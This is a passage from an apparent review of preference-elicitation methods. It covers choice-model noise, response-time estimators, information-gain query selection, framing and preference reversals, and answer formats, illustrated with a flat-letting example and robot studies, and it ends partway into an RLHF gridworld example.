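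The softmax has another weakness that changing β can't fix. It makes errors on easy questions extremely rare, but people can misclick on any question. At β = 2, the chance of choosing D over C is below 2%, and with a gap of 5 points it would be about 1 in 20,000. One misclick on such a pair could outweigh many correct answers. A common remedy is to add a lapse rate, a small fixed probability that the person answers at random. With a lapse rate of 2%, no answer can shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 99.

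### Errors that return with the question

A natural way to check a doubtful answer is to ask the question again. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of error, the majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But asking every question three times turns a session of ten questions into one of thirty.

Repeating a question helps only with what Chen and Wong call random errors, such as misclicks, which may not happen the second time. Persistent errors recur every time the question is asked. In their example, a buyer compares a car priced at $5,000 with another whose price has dropped from $10,000 to $5,000. The first car is slightly better for her, but the discount leads her to pick the second every time. A majority vote would confirm the mistake, and a Bayesian system that treats the repeats as independent would assign the wrong preference a higher probability after each answer.

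A random error can also become persistent when people recognise a repeated question and give the same answer to be consistent. Disguising the repeat, as the kidney studies did, makes this less likely. Chen and Wong warn that asking a customer to compare the same two cars three times, without a disguise, would confuse the customer.

Vayanos and colleagues rule out repeating a question, since in the worst case a different question is at least as useful. Chen and Wong design their algorithms as if every error were persistent and use answers about other pairs to correct the errors. This also covers random errors. In most of their experiments, the algorithms found the best option almost every time. The closest earlier method, which repeats questions and takes a majority vote, lost more than 10% of its accuracy when the errors were persistent instead of random.

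This approach assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but the discount example shows how that can fail. A buyer who falls for one discount will probably fall for others, so new pairs with new discounts would repeat the error. The same goes for the renter in a hurry who reads only the rents.

Such a bias also exceeds the error budget, which grows slowly because it is based on shocks cancelling out. If every answer needs an allowance of 0.1, four answers need 0.4, but the budget for four answers is 0.36, so the site would discard the true weights. If the bias is completely regular, no analysis of the choices alone can reveal it, because a renter who ignores location and a renter who doesn't care about it give the same answers. To tell them apart, the site has to change how it presents the flats or collect data other than the choices.

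### What response times add

A site can record, without extra questions, how long each answer takes. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are nearly equal. The drift-diffusion model from psychology expresses this tendency as a formula.

In the model, a person first takes in the question during a period called the non-decision time, then accumulates evidence about the two options. On average, the evidence moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the score gap, g, but random noise pushes it back and forth. Each option has a barrier, one on either side of the starting point at distance a, and the person picks the option whose barrier the evidence reaches first. More cautious people have a larger a, so they take longer and make fewer errors.

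If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model gives

P(person picks A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2a × g)]

average choice = tanh(a × g)

average decision time = (a / g) × tanh(a × g)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first line is the softmax with β = 2a, so the barrier acts as a consistency parameter. Dividing the second line by the third cancels the tanh and leaves g / a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution.

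Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, build an estimator on this ratio. For each pair, they divide the person's average choice by the average decision time, then fit the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. The fitted weights are all divided by *a*, which does not change the person's ranking of the options.

The table shows what the times contribute for a person with a = 1. The last column gives the number of answers without times needed to match the precision of one answer with its time. It follows from the large-sample formulas that Li and colleagues derive.

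| Score gap | Picks A | Average decision time | Answers without times per timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s | 1 |
| 1.4 | 94% | 0.63 s | 2.9 |
| 2.8 | 99.6% | 0.35 s | 24 |

When someone picks A almost every time, it is hard to tell from their choices alone whether their preference is strong or very strong, but their response times distinguish the two. When they like both options about equally, response times add no information beyond the choices.

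A system that learns only from choices has to ask people to compare options they like almost equally, and these are the questions they answer least consistently. If the system also measures response times, it can learn from easy questions too, which people answer faster.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with data from three earlier experiments on food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used the fitted models to simulate answers to new questions, with a limit on the total answering time. In all three datasets, the estimator that used times found the person's best option more reliably than the one that used only choices. A choice-only version that focused on close calls did worse than both. The fitted barriers ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5, another sign that one fixed consistency parameter does not suit everyone. But because the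 drift-diffusion model generated the answers and times in the test, the results show how much the method gains if that model describes people accurately.

The ratio also needs several answers to the same question before its averages become stable. With a single answer it is erratic, because the same choice gives a strength of 5 if made in 0.2 seconds and 1 if made in 1 second. An estimator that relies on repeated answers has all the problems of asking the same question again.

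Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove the need for repeats. They first predict the average time for each question from its features, which lets them combine answers to many different questions. The danger is that errors in the predicted time carry over to the preferences. If the prediction t is 20% too high, a simple division makes the preference strength 17% too low. They therefore fit the strength r by minimising the average of a corrected squared error:

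[Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t]²

Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded decision time, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength, which can come from the choices alone. The middle term uses the recorded time to offset the error in t. If either r₀ or t is exactly right, the other's error has no effect on average. If both are wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. For a true strength of 1.4, with t 20% too high and r₀ 20% too low, the result is 3% too low.

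Sawarni and colleagues prove that, as preferences get stronger, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially, while the error of their estimate grows much more slowly. Their method also works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. It had the lowest error in three sets of experiments, one of which used images from a public dataset of preferences. In these experiments too, the drift-diffusion model generated all the choices and response times.

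### Distraction, reading time and slow pages

Neither group tested its estimator on people answering live, so we can only infer how either estimator would behave outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues name unreliable response times as a limitation, especially in online studies where attention varies.

Suppose a doorbell rings while a renter is answering one of ten questions, each with a gap of 1.4. That answer takes 30 seconds, while the other nine average 0.63 seconds. The delay lowers the estimated strength from 1.4 to 0.25, so a clear preference looks like a near-tie.

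For one of their datasets, Li and colleagues followed earlier practice and removed response times more than five standard deviations above the person's mean. That is reasonable with about 170 answers per person, but the rule can't remove anything when there are fewer than 27. In a session of ten, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. Sawarni and colleagues instead cap the influence of very long times, which introduces a small bias. If the site counted every time above 5 seconds as 5 seconds, the estimate for this renter would be 0.83, which is better but still well short.

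Reading time can also distort estimates of how strong a preference is. In the food experiments, the non-decision time averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and leaving it in the recorded times made little difference. But a description of two flats may take 5 seconds to read, and if the site leaves those seconds in, a preference that is twice as strong appears only 1.2 times as strong. Subtracting a constant would solve this if every description took equally long to read, but Sawarni and colleagues note that with text the non-decision time may depend on what the person is reading. In the table above, the average times for gaps of 1.4 and 2.8 differ by 0.28 seconds, a difference that the time to read one extra sentence could hide.

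Response time is informative in some tasks that involve reading. In one of the kidney studies, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer to a pair. But they saw the same pair each time, so the amount of reading did not change. An active system that keeps asking new questions lacks this control unless it estimates reading time from the length of the text.

Site delays can also distort the response times. If the clock starts when the server sends the question, a renter with a slow connection will seem to have weak preferences. A constant delay could be counted as non-decision time, but loading times vary from photo to photo, so the clock should start on the renter's device once both flats are fully visible.

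If the site treats quick answers as signs of strong preference, it will rely most on a bored renter's least considered answers, such as random clicks after 0.3 seconds. A renter who reads only the rents also answers quickly, so their response times would make the site more confident in the wrong weights.

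## Choosing questions that people can answer

Instead of correcting for unreliable answers, a system can try to avoid the questions that produce them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how a selection rule can end up choosing them. In its example, a household robot that picks up plates from the kitchen table has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. The robot starts out considering every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, and it asks whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. If the owner never made mistakes, this would be an excellent question, because either answer would rule out half the range. But a real owner can only guess, because nobody can see the difference between these two speeds.

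A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second would split the range at the same point, and the owner could easily tell the two apart. A good selection rule should therefore rank this question higher.

### Why volume removal favours identical options

Volume removal, the older selection rule from the first section, gives both questions the same score. It picks the query with the highest value of

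volume removed = average of [1 − P(answer, if the weights are w)]

where the average runs over the possible answers and over the candidate weights, each in proportion to its probability. The formula measures how much belief an answer takes away in the Bayesian update, before the system rescales what is left.

Suppose the system expects the person to pick A with probability p. Picking A then removes a share 1 − p of the total belief, and picking B removes a share p. The expected removal is

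p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. If the site shows the renter the same flat twice, they pick each copy with probability 0.5 whatever their weights are, so the query reaches the maximum. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and that K identical options reach it.

The rule measures how much probability an answer removes, but not whether it removes more from some hypotheses than from others. If the renter chooses between two copies of flat A, the site halves the probability of both the thrifty and central hypotheses, then rescales them to their original values.

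Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best query, which tends to get stuck at queries that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. These queries can be more informative than the true optimum. Banning identical options would not solve the problem, because pairs that are almost identical score just as well.

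### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Expected information gain does not have this flaw. The first section defined it as the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, but the same number also comes from a formula about the answer:

EIG(query) = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the weights are w)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which is the person's own uncertainty when they choose. A query therefore scores well if the system cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

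If the renter is equally likely to be thrifty or central, the first term for flats A and B is 1 bit. At 80% reliability, the second term is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits, as before. At 95% reliability, the second term would fall to 0.29 bits and the gain would rise to 0.71 bits. According to the softmax, the site can reach 95% reliability by offering flats that differ more, such as flat F, which scores 5.2 for cheapness and 1 for closeness, and flat G, which has the reverse scores.

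| Query | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A or an identical flat | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flat A or flat B | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.50 |
| Flat F or flat G | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.50 |
| Flat C or flat D (C is better on both features) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.21 |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score. Information gain gives them different scores, and it gives the last query a score of zero, however easy that query is to answer.

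Suppose the robot's owner scores a speed one point lower for every metre per second it differs from the speed they want, and that β = 1. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then yields less than 0.01 bits on average, while asking about 2.5 and 7.5 yields 0.74 bits.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a system using information gain to plan only one question ahead needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence to collect 90% of that sequence's information.

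A comparison of information gain and volume removal used four robot tasks, with 100 simulated users each. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and users gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal and slightly fewer than with random questions. The reduction in wrong answers was largest early in the session, before most of the useful questions came down to a choice between nearly equal options.

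### Letting people answer "about equal"

When close calls are unavoidable, the system can stop forcing a choice. Bıyık and colleagues add an indifference option, "About Equal", with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(picks A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + U(B) − U(A))]

P(picks B) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + U(A) − U(B))]

P(says "about equal") = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(picks A) × P(picks B)

At δ = 0, nobody says "about equal" and the formulas reduce to the ordinary softmax. At δ = 1, someone who values both options equally says "about equal" 46% of the time. A thrifty renter who compares flats A and B picks A 60% of the time, says "about equal" 32% of the time and picks B 8% of the time. If the renter has to choose a flat, they pick B 20% of the time.

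In this example, offering the extra answer slightly raises the site's expected information gain, from 0.28 to 0.32 bits, because the choices that people do make are more reliable. If the site also considers a third kind of renter, who cares equally about both features, "about equal" becomes evidence that the renter is of this kind, since such renters give that answer more often than the others do.

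In the simulations, the indifference option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers, because discarding them slowed learning noticeably in three of the four tasks. The option still helped when each simulated user had a different δ and the system had to learn it along with the weights. But the simulated users followed the formulas exactly. People may also say "about equal" because they are tired or don't want to think, and the system would then wrongly treat those answers as indifference.

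### The first test with people

Bıyık and colleagues went back to forced choices for their user study. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 taught a real robot arm to reach for something among obstacles. The researchers first had participants rank the features, to encourage consistent answers. Each participant then answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which rule had chosen each one.

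After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and the information gain questions were significantly easier in all three tasks. Participants also reported whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, while information gain produced few, and this difference was significant in both simulated tasks. Finally, in those two tasks, participants watched one motion based on what each rule had learned and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

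This is good evidence against volume removal, but it does not show that people find information gain questions easier than random ones, because the study with people included no random questions. In the simulations, information gain's advantage over random questions was small. The ranking exercise may also have made participants more consistent than people who answer without preparation.

### Pairs that are too different

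With a standard choice model, information gain can favour extreme options that no one would seriously consider. In the table of flats, F and G beat A and B because they are further apart, and by the same reasoning a pair even further apart would beat F and G.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical, but also when they are so different that there is no common ground for a comparison. They describe a person by an ideal point, the combination of features that the person would like best. Their choice model is

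P(picks A) = S[(d_B − d_A) / (σ₀ × √(d_A² + d_B²))]

where d_A and d_B are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal point, σ₀ sets the amount of noise, and S is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. The denominator grows when both options are far from what the person wants, so a given difference between them counts for less.

Suppose a renter's ideal flat has 70 square metres, σ₀ is 0.5 and S is the logistic function. The site offers three pairs of flats, each centred on 60 square metres:

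| Sizes offered | Chance that the renter picks the larger flat |
|---|---|
| 58 or 62 m² | 73% |
| 50 or 70 m² | 88% |
| 10 or 110 m² | 73% |

With this model, the most informative pair of options lies on either side of the system's best estimate of the person's ideal point, at a moderate distance and along the direction in which the system is least certain. As a first approximation, each option should be about as far from the estimate as the true ideal point is likely to be. If the site estimates 60 square metres with a standard deviation of 10, it should offer 50 and 70. The options move closer together as the estimate improves. The Info-Synth method constructs such a pair directly instead of searching a ready-made pool. If only certain options are available, it then looks for a similar pair among them.

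On simulated users, Info-Synth did about as well as the closest earlier method when answers had almost no noise, and better when they were noisier. But the earlier method was not designed for this choice model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth. Nadagouda and colleagues also tested Info-Synth on recorded judgments of text summaries by three people, who had each made between 837 and 1,874 comparisons. It predicted preferences about as accurately as an exhaustive search and took less time. In a third test, a program answered in place of a person, comparing the movements of a simulated robot.

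None of these tests involved live participants or measured how easy the questions were. The program in the robot test also became more reliable as the difference between two movements grew, so no pair was too different for it to compare. It is therefore still unclear whether the model describes real people.

### Options that somebody would want

Another way to avoid strange comparisons is to offer only options that would be the best choice for someone. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible sets of weights from the system's current belief and keeps a diverse selection. For each set, the system computes the best path for a robot if those weights were correct. It then asks about the pair of paths with the highest information gain. On the letting site, the renter would compare the best flat for someone who cares most about low rent with the best flat for someone who cares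 most about a central location.

CRED also changes the surroundings. If the thrifty renter and the central renter would choose the same flat, that choice doesn't help the site tell them apart, but the site could describe an imaginary neighbourhood where their favourites differ. CRED similarly rearranges the objects on a table or swaps the surfaces of streets, searching for the arrangement that makes the question most informative. Searching over both questions and surroundings takes a lot of computation.

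Tung and colleagues ran a within-subject study in which 25 people each tried all three methods on two tasks, with only six queries per task. In one task, a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. One rival method proposed variations on the path that looked best so far. The other generated random paths in random surroundings and used the most informative pair as the query.

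| Median result | CRED | Random paths | Variations on the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct scores, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the correct scores, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on the demands and frustrations of a task. CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random paths in the table task.

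In simulations of the delivery task, the random paths had been competitive with CRED, partly because they did not have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features. But Tung and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting them, even though the system had selected these pairs by information gain, the same criterion that Bıyık and colleagues recommend for finding easy questions. A path that never reaches the destination may have a clear score in the formula and still make no sense to the person watching it.

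To check their results against a known answer, Tung and colleagues told participants which behaviour to prefer. The ratings therefore measure how easy it was to apply an assigned preference. Someone who is still working out what they want may find the same questions harder.

### Telling people what to look at

A question can also be hard to answer because it contains too much information. Merker and colleagues, whose robot arm carries objects through a cluttered space, address this by telling people which feature the robot needs to learn about.

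In this set-up, a person first demonstrates the task, and the robot works out which features the demonstrations taught well and which ones the person neglected. It starts the questions with an informed prior, an initial belief that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they suggested about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features, because the robot is uncertain about them. The robot also names the neglected feature and tells the person, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The choice model has a separate β for each feature, and after such an explanation β is set to zero for every feature except the one the robot named.

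In the user study, twelve participants tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanations (with or without), and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. As in the CRED study, the researchers told them what the robot should do: keep a coffee mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person.

After ten questions, the informed prior and the explanations had each significantly improved what the robot learned, by about the same amount. Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But only the explanations made the task easier for people:

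| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 24.7 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 |
| Ordinary prior with explanations | 17.6 |
| Informed prior with explanations | 17.2 |

Participants also rated the questions as significantly easier to answer and clearer in purpose when they came with explanations. The informed prior had no significant effect on either rating. At least in this small study, then, more informative questions were not necessarily easier to answer. Participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about, but another liked balancing the features themselves.

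That second participant had a point. If the letting site tells a renter to compare only the distance to the centre, almost anyone will pick the closer flat. The site learns that distance matters, but not how much rent the renter would pay for a shorter commute. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. The answers contained no information about how to balance the neglected feature against the others. If a renter instead ignores the instruction and weighs everything, the site will wrongly attribute the whole choice to distance.

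The study also tested the method under easier conditions than those of everyday use. A simulated teacher provided the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In practice, the robot would have to infer this list and would sometimes get it wrong.

Merker and colleagues also compared the two conditions that included explanations with an earlier experiment, in which 12 other people had corrected the robot by physically guiding its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but the difference was not significant. Without physical demand, the figures were 20.1 and 22.7. Answering questions is clearly less physically demanding, but this comparison gives little reason to think that it takes less mental effort.

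### When the choice model misjudges difficulty

Apart from the explanations, all these methods use a choice model to predict how easy a question is, rather than measuring it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as this model. If the model is wrong, the system may predict with high confidence that a question is easy when it is not.

The softmax predicts reliability from the score gap alone, but Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, provide evidence that people also struggle when a choice involves large trade-offs. In their example, someone uses 11 gigabytes a month on a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. Switching to a plan at $11 plus $3.45, or to one at $32 plus $1.60, would save them $10 to $11 a month. The first switch is obviously a good deal, but it takes some arithmetic to see that the second is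 too.

In their model, the ease of a comparison increases with the ratio

|U(A) − U(B)| / (|w₁ × difference in feature 1| + |w₂ × difference in feature 2| + …)

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. For the phone plans, it is 0.99 for the first switch and 0.20 for the second.

For a thrifty renter, flat A beats flat B by 1.4 points, and the weighted differences between them add up to 2, so the ratio is 0.7. Flat F beats flat G by 2.94 points, but the differences add up to 4.2, so the ratio is again 0.7. If Shubatt and Yang are right, choosing between F and G is no easier than choosing between A and B, even though F and G differ more. The answer would still be 80% reliable, and the site would gain 0.28 bits from it instead of the expected 0.71.

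The researchers tested the model on large sets of choices between products with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question when its trade-offs were the most complex than when they were the simplest. Neither near-indifference nor differences between people could fully explain this. In the product experiments, the researchers fixed the value of each feature, so people didn't have to work out what they wanted, but they still found the trade-offs hard.

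A system could use this ratio in its choice model, but it could not just pick the easiest questions, because the ratio is highest for pairs like flats C and D, which reveal nothing about the weights. As a compromise, Bıyık and colleagues suggest penalizing queries in which no single feature differs much more than the rest. They tested this only on simulated users.

When the right model is unknown, it is safer to assume that people are less reliable than they seem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high, which makes a system overconfident, does more damage than setting it too low. Even for someone who never errs, a low β makes the system less confident but does not rule out the right answer. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022)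 similarly proposes assuming noisier answers to reduce the bias that arises when adaptive questions rely on the wrong model of preferences.

Ghosal and colleagues also show that β affects which type of question a system should ask. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when they were not. They then had seven people choose between pairs of routes through a grid and also steer a figure through it with slippery controls, which made demonstrations difficult. Estimating a separate β for each type of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and the benefit was particularly large when the system could choose between the two types. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because participants answered those almost perfectly.

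To estimate β, the researchers gave people a known goal and counted how often they failed to follow it. A letting site could ask a renter to choose flats for a friend who cares mostly about rent. The answers would show how often the renter misreads a description or miscalculates, but not how much they hesitate over what they want for themselves.

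## How wording, answer format and training change the answers

All the methods so far treat an answer as evidence of weights that existed before the site asked. But people often work out what they prefer only when asked, and the form of the question can then affect what they decide.

### Preferences that people form while answering

*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on these constructed preferences. According to one theory, people build an answer from whatever they remember at that moment, and their mood influences what they remember first. Making a choice can also change what people value. In experiments the review describes, while people were still deciding, they came to care more about the strengths of the option they later chose and less about those of the other option.

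The best-known demonstration that wording matters comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first was chosen by 72% of people and the second by 28%. A second group read the same two programmes described by how many people would die, and most of them chose the second programme.

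The answer format can have a similar effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the risky bet are each worth about $3.95 on average. Across six such pairs, the students chose the safe bet about half the time. After an hour of other work, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the risky one, but in 83% of the cases in which students had chosen the safe bet, they asked for more money for the risky one. The opposite reversal occurred in only 6% of the cases in which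 they had chosen the risky bet. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so near-indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices.

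Money and careful thought reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash, answered everything three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the risky one 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

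### One set of weights for two kinds of answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who had faced a similar pair of bets, with prizes in points. He chose the safe bet all three times. He then priced it at 400 points each time and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices consistently favored the safe bet and his prices the risky one, so a test that repeated questions in only one format would not have detected the contradiction.

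A method that assumes fixed weights cannot represent a renter whose weights change with the answer format. Suppose a renter chooses flat A over flat B as if cheapness had a weight of 0.6 but, when asked the most they would pay for each, names a higher figure for B, as if the weight were 0.4. If the site pools equal amounts of evidence from both formats, its estimate will settle near 0.5, which implies that the renter is indifferent between the two flats. More answers would only reduce the uncertainty around an estimate that fits neither format. Learning the renter's consistency would not help, even with a separate β for each format, because β allows for errors but not for different weights.

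One way to avoid preference reversals is to use a single answer format. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) inferred what bets were worth to people from repeated choices instead of asking for a price. The reversals largely disappeared, although the same people showed a very strong reversal pattern when they stated values directly. Choices between two options therefore seem fairly consistent with one another, which is reassuring for the many systems that use only such choices.

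Choices may not reveal the true weights any better than prices do. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were also making choices, and their preferences depended on the wording. A sensible rule is to ask in the form that the real decision will take. If the renter will pick a flat from a list, choices are the better guide, but if they will have to bid against other renters, the site should also ask about prices.

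### Choosing, ranking, rating and sliders

A system designer may still want a format that can carry more information than an A-or-B question. The maximum for any format is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| Format | Maximum information | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two options | 1 bit | Compare two options |
| Choose the best of four | 2 bits | Read four options and find the best |
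| Rate one option from 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits | Use the scale in the same way each time |
| Rank four options | 4.6 bits | Put all four in order, including any they would never pick |
| Set a slider with 101 positions | 6.7 bits | Turn a preference into a number |

These limits are a poor guide to how much a system learns. If a person might set the slider up to 10 positions higher or lower on another day, only about five settings are distinguishable, and the maximum falls from 6.7 bits to about 2.3.

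Rankings can also disappoint because they are worth the extra effort only if the added options help distinguish between the hypotheses. The usual choice model for rankings, called Plackett–Luce, applies the softmax repeatedly: the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Suppose the site asks the renter to rank flats A, B and E, where E is worth 1.95 to everyone. There are six possible rankings, so the maximum is 2.6 bits. But if the renter is equally likely to be thrifty or central, the expected gain is only 0.32 bits, compared with 0.28 for choosing between A and B. The renter has to read a third description, but this adds almost no information because E appeals equally to both kinds of renter.

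The effort a method takes only partly explains how much people like it. Pommeranz and colleagues had users express holiday preferences through ratings, emotional reactions and sorting. Users liked the mentally undemanding methods and found them easy, but among methods that let them express more, the effort they reported did not predict how much they liked the method. In a second experiment, people's willingness to give detailed feedback depended on how well they knew an item and what they thought of it. To add detail, they preferred describing their emotional reaction over using a finer rating scale. In a third study, people found it helpful to explore how their preferences affected the outcomes, but did not want extra work that seemed unnecessary.

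The same review describes an experiment in which decision support software either asked users to rate the importance of each feature separately or forced them to say which of two features mattered more. The forced comparisons made users feel more effort and inner conflict, think the system was less accurate, and be less willing to accept it. Users compared abstract features, such as salary and holidays, so the result may not apply to a choice between two actual flats.

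Sliders can provide more information if the system treats each movement as a reaction to the options on display. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body, in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*. Every plan trades radiation to the tumour against radiation to healthy organs. A clinician sets a soft bound, the target they hope for, and a hard bound, the limit they will not cross. For example, they might want to treat more than 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%. In each round, the system shows a few plans and the clinician can move only one bound, so that the trade-offs don't overwhelm them.

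When the clinician moves a slider, the system treats the new position as a noisy measurement of the bound the clinician really wants. It also infers a ranking of all the plans on display, with those closest to the new bound ranked highest, and uses the Plackett–Luce formula to update its belief about the weights. A ranking of five plans could carry up to 6.9 bits, although the clinician has only moved one slider.

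But the clinician did not give that ranking. Suppose a renter sees flats at 980, 900 and 750 euros a month and lowers their maximum rent to 1,000. The same rule would rank the 980-euro flat first and the 750-euro flat last. That order is right if the renter is exploring what they can get for 1,000 euros, but reversed if they have just realised that they need to save money. Chen and colleagues report that the full method improved efficiency and confidence in a user study on choosing images for magazine covers. This supports the interface as a whole, but does not show that the inferred rankings match what users would have said. Asking some users to rank the options after they move a bound would test this directly.

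### Left or right, first or last

Even within one format, an option's position can affect the answer. Suppose a renter values two flats equally but picks the one on the left 60% of the time. If the site always puts the cheaper flat on the left, this habit looks like a preference for low rent. With flats A and B and β = 1, the site would eventually estimate a weight of 0.6 on cheapness instead of 0.5.

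Random placement fixes this on average. The renter picks the cheaper flat 60% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right, averaging 50%. When one flat is clearly better, a small error remains. A thrifty renter with the same habit picks flat A 79.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% without the habit.

In 11% of ten-question sessions, random placement still puts the cheaper flat on the same side at least eight times. A site can avoid this by putting it on each side exactly five times, or it can record the positions and add a term to the choice model for the renter's tendency to pick the left or right option.

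Question order is harder to deal with. In a fixed questionnaire, researchers can shuffle the questions for each participant so that order effects average out over the group. An active system cannot do this because each question depends on the earlier answers. Research on constructed preferences suggests that choosing the cheap flat might make a renter care more about rent. If it does, the renter's next answer will seem to confirm the first, and the site will assign a higher probability to a preference that its own opening question helped to create.

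Randomisation can at least reveal this problem. A site could randomly assign users different opening questions and compare the weights it learns for each group. Since chance assigns the groups, a consistent difference between them would be an effect of the opening question. The site could also ask a few randomly drawn questions near the end of each session and check whether the learned weights predict the answers.

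### Fitting people to the model

If a question influences its answer, a designer might use that influence on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer as the choice model predicts, instead of looking for a more accurate model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour.

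In the experiments, people compare two short paths that a vehicle drives on a grid. In a simple example, each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 50 points and ends the trip. These numbers are the reward function, which serves as the preference weights. One path picks up more points, and the other makes better progress towards the goal.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal and both paths are three moves long. On the coin path, it drives away from the goal and collects a coin. On the goal path, it drives straight towards the goal without reaching it.

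| | Coin path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the three moves | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 8 + 50 = 40 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |
| Shortfall from the best score at the start (45) | 5 | 0 |

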